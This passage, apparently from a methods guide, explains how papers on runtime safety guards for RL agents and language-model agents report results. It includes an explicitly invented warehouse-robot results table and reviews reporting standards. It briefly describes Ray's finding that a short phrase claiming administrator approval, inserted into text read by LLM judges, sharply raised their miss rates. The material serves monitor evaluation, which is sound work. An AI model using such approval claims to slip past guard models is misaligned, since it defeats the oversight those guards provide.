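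Even the ablation study has some unequal tuning. Its docking reward was designed with PPO in mind, and Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that this helps explain why SAC struggled. PPO's settings also look like they came from a search (a learning rate of 0.001344, for example), while SAC's are round numbers such as 0.001. This weakens the conclusion that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a safeguard, though it doesn't affect comparisons among PPO agents.

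Papers need to state the conditions precisely, because small errors can change the task. Hamilton and colleagues give the pendulum's safety limit as 1 radian, "≈ ±46°", but 1 radian is about 57°. The 46° matches the widest starting angle, 0.8 radians. Anyone who rebuilt the task with 46° as the limit would start some episodes right at that limit.

Choosing which results to publish can also bias a comparison. If runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten is on average about 7.7 points above the method's true mean, so reporting only that run makes the method look much better than it is. Choosing among checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved during training, can cause the same bias. If a team saves 20 checkpoints, all with a true success rate of 85%, and tests each on 100 episodes, the best will typically score about 91% by luck. The team can avoid this by choosing a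 checkpoint on one set of episodes and reporting its result on another.

To compare ways of intervening, such as replacement and projection, researchers also need a common safety check. Krasowski and colleagues gave all their safeguards the same set of safe states, so differences in the results come from how each safeguard changes the action. This restricted them to small systems, because converting the set into a usable form takes too much computation when a system has many variables.

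They also describe an earlier driving study that compared masking with projection, but the masked agent could choose from only three actions while the projection agent had a continuous range. The masked agent reached its goal less often, which may be because its choice of actions was so coarse. If a paper's contribution is a better safety check, it should instead vary the check and keep the type of intervention the same.

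For guards on language-model agents, the conditions to match include the model version, the tools, the set of attacks and the number of times the agent may retry.

### A complete results table

The table below uses invented numbers for a simulated warehouse robot that delivers pallets and must stay out of an area reserved for people. All agents train with the same reward, which includes a penalty for entering the area. One group trains without a safeguard, one with a safeguard that stops the robot, and one with a safeguard that slows it to the highest safe speed.

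Each method has 20 training runs. The team tests every agent on 200 episodes, and repeats the test with the safeguard off for the two groups that have one. An episode ends when the robot delivers the pallet or after 500 steps, and it counts as unsafe if the robot enters the area at any point. The team labels a proposed action as acceptable or unsafe by carrying it out in a copy of the simulation. The ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals over whole runs.

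| | No safeguard | Full stop | Speed limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Test episodes | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total steps | 1,200,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,280,000 |
| Unsafe episodes | 320 (8.0%) | 8 (0.2%) | 40 (1.0%) |
| Interval over runs | 6.3% to 9.7% | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.2% to 2.5% |
| Worst run | 16.0% | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Override rate | not applicable | 6.0% | 1.0% |
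| Episodes with any override | not applicable | 70% | 15% |
| False-block rate | not applicable | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Task success | 87.0% | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Interval over runs | 84.9% to 89.1% | 75.4% to 80.6% | 83.9% to 88.1% |
| Task success, safeguard off | 87.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Unsafe episodes, safeguard off | 8.0% | 45.0% | 6.0% |
| Interval over runs | 6.3% to 9.7% | 38.6% to 51.4% | 4.3% to 7.7% |

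The full stop gives the lowest violation rate as long as it keeps working, but task success is 9 percentage points lower than without a safeguard, and episodes are a third longer. It also blocks many safe actions. Because it misses almost no unsafe proposals, readers can work out from the override rate and the false-block rate that about 2% of proposals were unsafe. Wrongly blocked actions therefore make up about 4% of all proposals, or two thirds of the overrides.

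The speed limiter is the better choice if the safeguard is likely to fail. The full-stop agents depend heavily on their safeguard, and 45% of their episodes are unsafe without it, compared with 6% for the limiter agents. If a safeguard is out of action in a share $f$ of episodes, the two overall rates are equal when

$$0.2(1-f) + 45f = 1.0(1-f) + 6f,$$

which gives $f$ = 2%. Above that, the limiter is safer overall. Task success would not have revealed the full-stop agents' dependence, because it rises from 78% to 84% when nothing halts them.

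One agent accounts for 30 of the limiter's 40 unsafe episodes. It had violations in 15% of its 200 episodes, while the other 19 agents together had 10 in 3,800, or 0.26%, which is close to the full stop's rate. A company that tests every agent before using it could discard the bad one and get most of the full stop's safety without its drawbacks. The risk would be much greater for a company that retrains a robot at each warehouse and doesn't test the result.

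Several tempting conclusions don't follow from this table:

- The full stop may not prevent bad training runs. None of its 20 agents was as unsafe as the limiter's worst, but with no such agent in 20 runs, the upper bound on how often one occurs is still 14%.
- Training with the limiter may not make agents safer on their own. With the safeguard off, the limiter agents' unsafe rate is 2 points below that of agents trained without one, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4.5 points below to 0.5 above.
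- The limiter may or may not reduce task success. The observed loss is 1 point, and the interval runs from a loss of 4 to a gain of 2.
- Adding either safeguard to existing robots might give different results, because the team never tested the agents trained without a safeguard with one switched on.

The table also doesn't show how many deliveries were safe. With the safeguard off, the full-stop agents delivered the pallet in 84% of episodes and entered the area in 45%. The share of episodes with a safe delivery could be anywhere from 39% to 55%, depending on how many episodes included both. A row for safe deliveries would give the exact share. If the robots were learning in a real warehouse, the paper would also need to report violations during training.

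### Comparing papers that report less

Few papers include all of these figures, but readers can sometimes calculate a missing one:

| The paper gives | Readers can calculate | They also need |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides or violations per episode | Rate per step | Mean episode length |
| Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Rate without the safeguard |
| Override rate and precision | False-block rate | Share of proposals that were unsafe |
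| Standard error or interval over runs | Standard deviation over runs | Number of runs |
| Standard deviation over pooled episodes | Only an upper limit on the standard deviation over runs | Number of runs |
| Masking ratio | No override rate | No other figure is enough |

Converting a count to a rate can reverse a ranking. Hamilton and colleagues tested docking agents that had trained with no safeguard and no penalty. With the safeguard off, the PPO agents averaged 132 speeding violations per episode and the SAC agents averaged 375, almost three times as many. But PPO episodes averaged 261 steps and SAC episodes 936, so the PPO agents were speeding on 51% of steps and the SAC agents on 40%. The SAC agents spent more time speeding in total, but a smaller share of each episode.

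The false-block rate takes slightly more work. If $R$ is the override rate and $u$ the share of proposals that were unsafe, then

$$f = \frac{R\,(1-\text{precision})}{1-u}.$$

For the full stop, two thirds of the overrides were incorrect, so $f = 0.06 \times 0.667 / 0.98$, or 4.1%. If unsafe proposals are rare, readers can leave out the denominator and still get a good estimate.

A spread over pooled episodes can't be converted into a spread over runs, as the even and uneven sets of runs showed, but it does set an upper limit. With $n$ runs of equal length, the standard deviation over runs is at most $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ times the pooled one. This limit is sometimes enough to show that two results differ. Hamilton and colleagues report returns of 2.08 ± 0.36 for docking agents trained with the explicit simplex safeguard and penalties, and −22.5 ± 10.8 for those trained with the safeguard but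 no penalty. Even if all the variation were between the ten runs, the 95% intervals would be no wider than ±0.3 and ±8.1, so the returns clearly differ. For docking success (88% and 85%), the same calculation allows intervals of up to ±24 and ±27 points, which are too wide to show whether the success rates differ.

No formula converts a masking ratio into an override rate. Finding out which forbidden actions a masked agent would have proposed requires a new test without the mask.

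### When to decline to rank

Readers should not rank two methods if the papers define violations differently, start episodes from different states, or end episodes under different rules, because no calculation can correct for those differences. They also should not rank the methods if the gap between them is smaller than the uncertainty could be. When a paper gives only a pooled spread, readers should use the upper limit of the uncertainty for this comparison.

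Readers may not be able to rank the methods even from a complete table. If one method is at least as good on every measure and clearly better on one, readers can prefer it without deciding which measures matter most. The speed limiter nearly meets this condition when compared with no safeguard. The full stop and the limiter each do better than the other on an important measure, so ranking them would depend on the intended use.

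A reviewer who declines to rank papers can still say which figure is missing and draw a narrower conclusion. For example, two papers might each show that their safeguard reduces violations in their own test, without showing which safeguard is better.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Ray proposes a minimum standard for papers on runtime guardrails, with four requirements:

- The rules the guard enforces, the facts it can check and the information it can trust. To test whether guards use such information, Ray paired identical actions and instructions, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version the higher risk score in 97% of 123 pairs, but one with 3 billion managed only 56%, where guessing would give 50%.
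- The intended rates of missed violations and false blocks, for example at most 5% missed with at most 10% of acceptable actions blocked.
- Whether the agent can tell that the guard has blocked it, with paired reruns to show how its behavior changes.
- The assumptions behind any safety certificate: which cases the researcher used to set the threshold, why new cases should resemble them, and how far an attacker could raise the miss rate.

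The last requirement can make a large difference. Suppose a certificate limits unsafe episodes to 5% in ordinary use, an episode has 20 steps, and an attacker can raise the chance of a miss by up to 2 percentage points per step. Ray's bound then becomes $5\% + 20 \times 2\% = 45\%$. Ray also tested 11 models as judges, adding to the text they read a short phrase that claimed an administrator's approval. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them. This test used one fixed threshold, so it doesn't measure the full margin in the bound, but it suggests that 2 points may be too low.

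Ray's standard suits guards on finished language-model agents. It doesn't require papers to report task success or the number of training runs, so a paper on training with a safeguard could meet the standard and still leave out much of the table above.

The checklist of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, covers more of the statistics. The current version asks whether a paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance. Its guidance tells researchers to state what source of variation the bars capture, how they were calculated, what assumptions were made, and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. It also warns against symmetric bars that include impossible values, such as negative error rates. This would rule out the 1.08 ± 1.92 overrides per episode that Hamilton and colleagues report for one group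 of docking agents, because the range extends below zero.

A paper can follow this guidance and still omit the variation between training runs, for example by correctly stating that its bars show the standard deviation over pooled test episodes. According to Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, the 2023 question gave the random seed after repeated runs as its example. The current guidance lists initialization and the "overall run" among several possible sources of variation, so it is less specific to reinforcement learning. Recht considers the original question reasonable but objects to the growing list of statistical rules. His objection has some force because one sentence requiring a result for each training run would help readers of safeguard papers more than most of the added detail.

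NeurIPS enforces its checklist lightly. It rejects submissions that leave the checklist out, but researchers may answer "no" to the error-bar question and explain why, for example that repeating the experiment would take too much computation. NeurIPS (2026) reminds reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. This is reasonable for a team that has enough compute for only one large training run, as long as the paper limits its claim to the agent it trained.

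McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* addresses selective reporting more directly. It asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range of settings the researchers tried, and how they picked the best. The NeurIPS checklist also asks whether the whole project used more computation than the published experiments, for instance on failed runs. A large unexplained gap between the two would be a reason to ask how many runs the researchers left out.

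The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as official guidance on evaluation statistics. It proposes models that divide the variation in results among its sources and estimate how difficult each test item is. According to NIST, it also separates two quantities that readers can confuse when a paper reports a single accuracy figure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions.

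The same distinction applies to guards. Suppose a guard written as ordinary program code handles 90 of 100 test cases correctly. A rerun would give the same result, so its score on that benchmark is 90% with no uncertainty. If the cases are a random sample of the requests it will receive, the 95% interval for its accuracy on all such requests is 83% to 94%. A paper should state which of these quantities its interval describes.

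NIST also has a draft on testing practice for language models and agents. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and described adoption as voluntary. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

### One score or several

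A single combined score makes ranking easy, but the ranking depends on how the score weighs safety against performance. The return that Hamilton and colleagues report is one such score, because it includes the penalties for speeding. With the explicit simplex safeguard on, PPO agents docked in 85% of episodes and had an average return of −22.5 after training with the safeguard and no penalty. SAC agents docked in only 0.3% of episodes after training without the safeguard but with the speeding penalty, yet their return was −0.7. Ten steps of speeding cancel out the reward for docking, so ranking the two groups by return alone would put the SAC agents first even though they almost never dock.

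For the warehouse robot, a simple score could be

$$\text{score} = \text{success rate} - \lambda \times \text{unsafe-episode rate},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of deliveries worth giving up to prevent one unsafe episode. With the figures in the table, having no safeguard scores highest if $\lambda$ is below 1/7, the limiter if it is between 1/7 and 10, and the full stop if it is above 10. A paper that used $\lambda = 20$ would recommend the full stop, and one that used $\lambda = 5$ would recommend the limiter, from the same data.

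A single score can also depend heavily on one training run without showing it. If the limiter's one bad agent were left out and task success stayed at 86%, the full stop would beat the limiter only if $\lambda$ were above about 127.

Combined scores are useful when a team has to pick one safeguard, because the formula makes explicit how the team weighs safety against performance. Automatic tuning also needs a single number to maximize. A paper that reports a combined score should still report the separate measures, the weight used, and the weights at which the ranking changes, so that readers with other priorities can make their own choice.

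Using the same measures in every paper similarly conflicts with choosing them for each task. Krasowski and colleagues call for common benchmarks, but note that the meaning of safety usually depends on the application, which makes methods built for different applications hard to compare. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's most recent draft as a structured way for organizations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. The comment period for the draft ended on October 6, 2026 (NIST, 2026).

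Customized measures are more relevant to the people who will use the system, but if every paper invents its own, the results can't be compared, and researchers have more freedom to choose whichever measure favors their method. A small fixed set avoids most of these problems: unsafe episodes and total steps, task success, override rate, false-block rate, results with the safeguard off, and one result per training run. Each paper can then add the measures its task requires, such as the size of corrections for a spacecraft or the number of addresses exposed for an email assistant.

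The fixed measures need to keep the same definition everywhere, even when that leaves a gap in the table. For a masking safeguard, the override rate should read "not applicable", and the share of actions the mask allows should go in a separate row under its own name.
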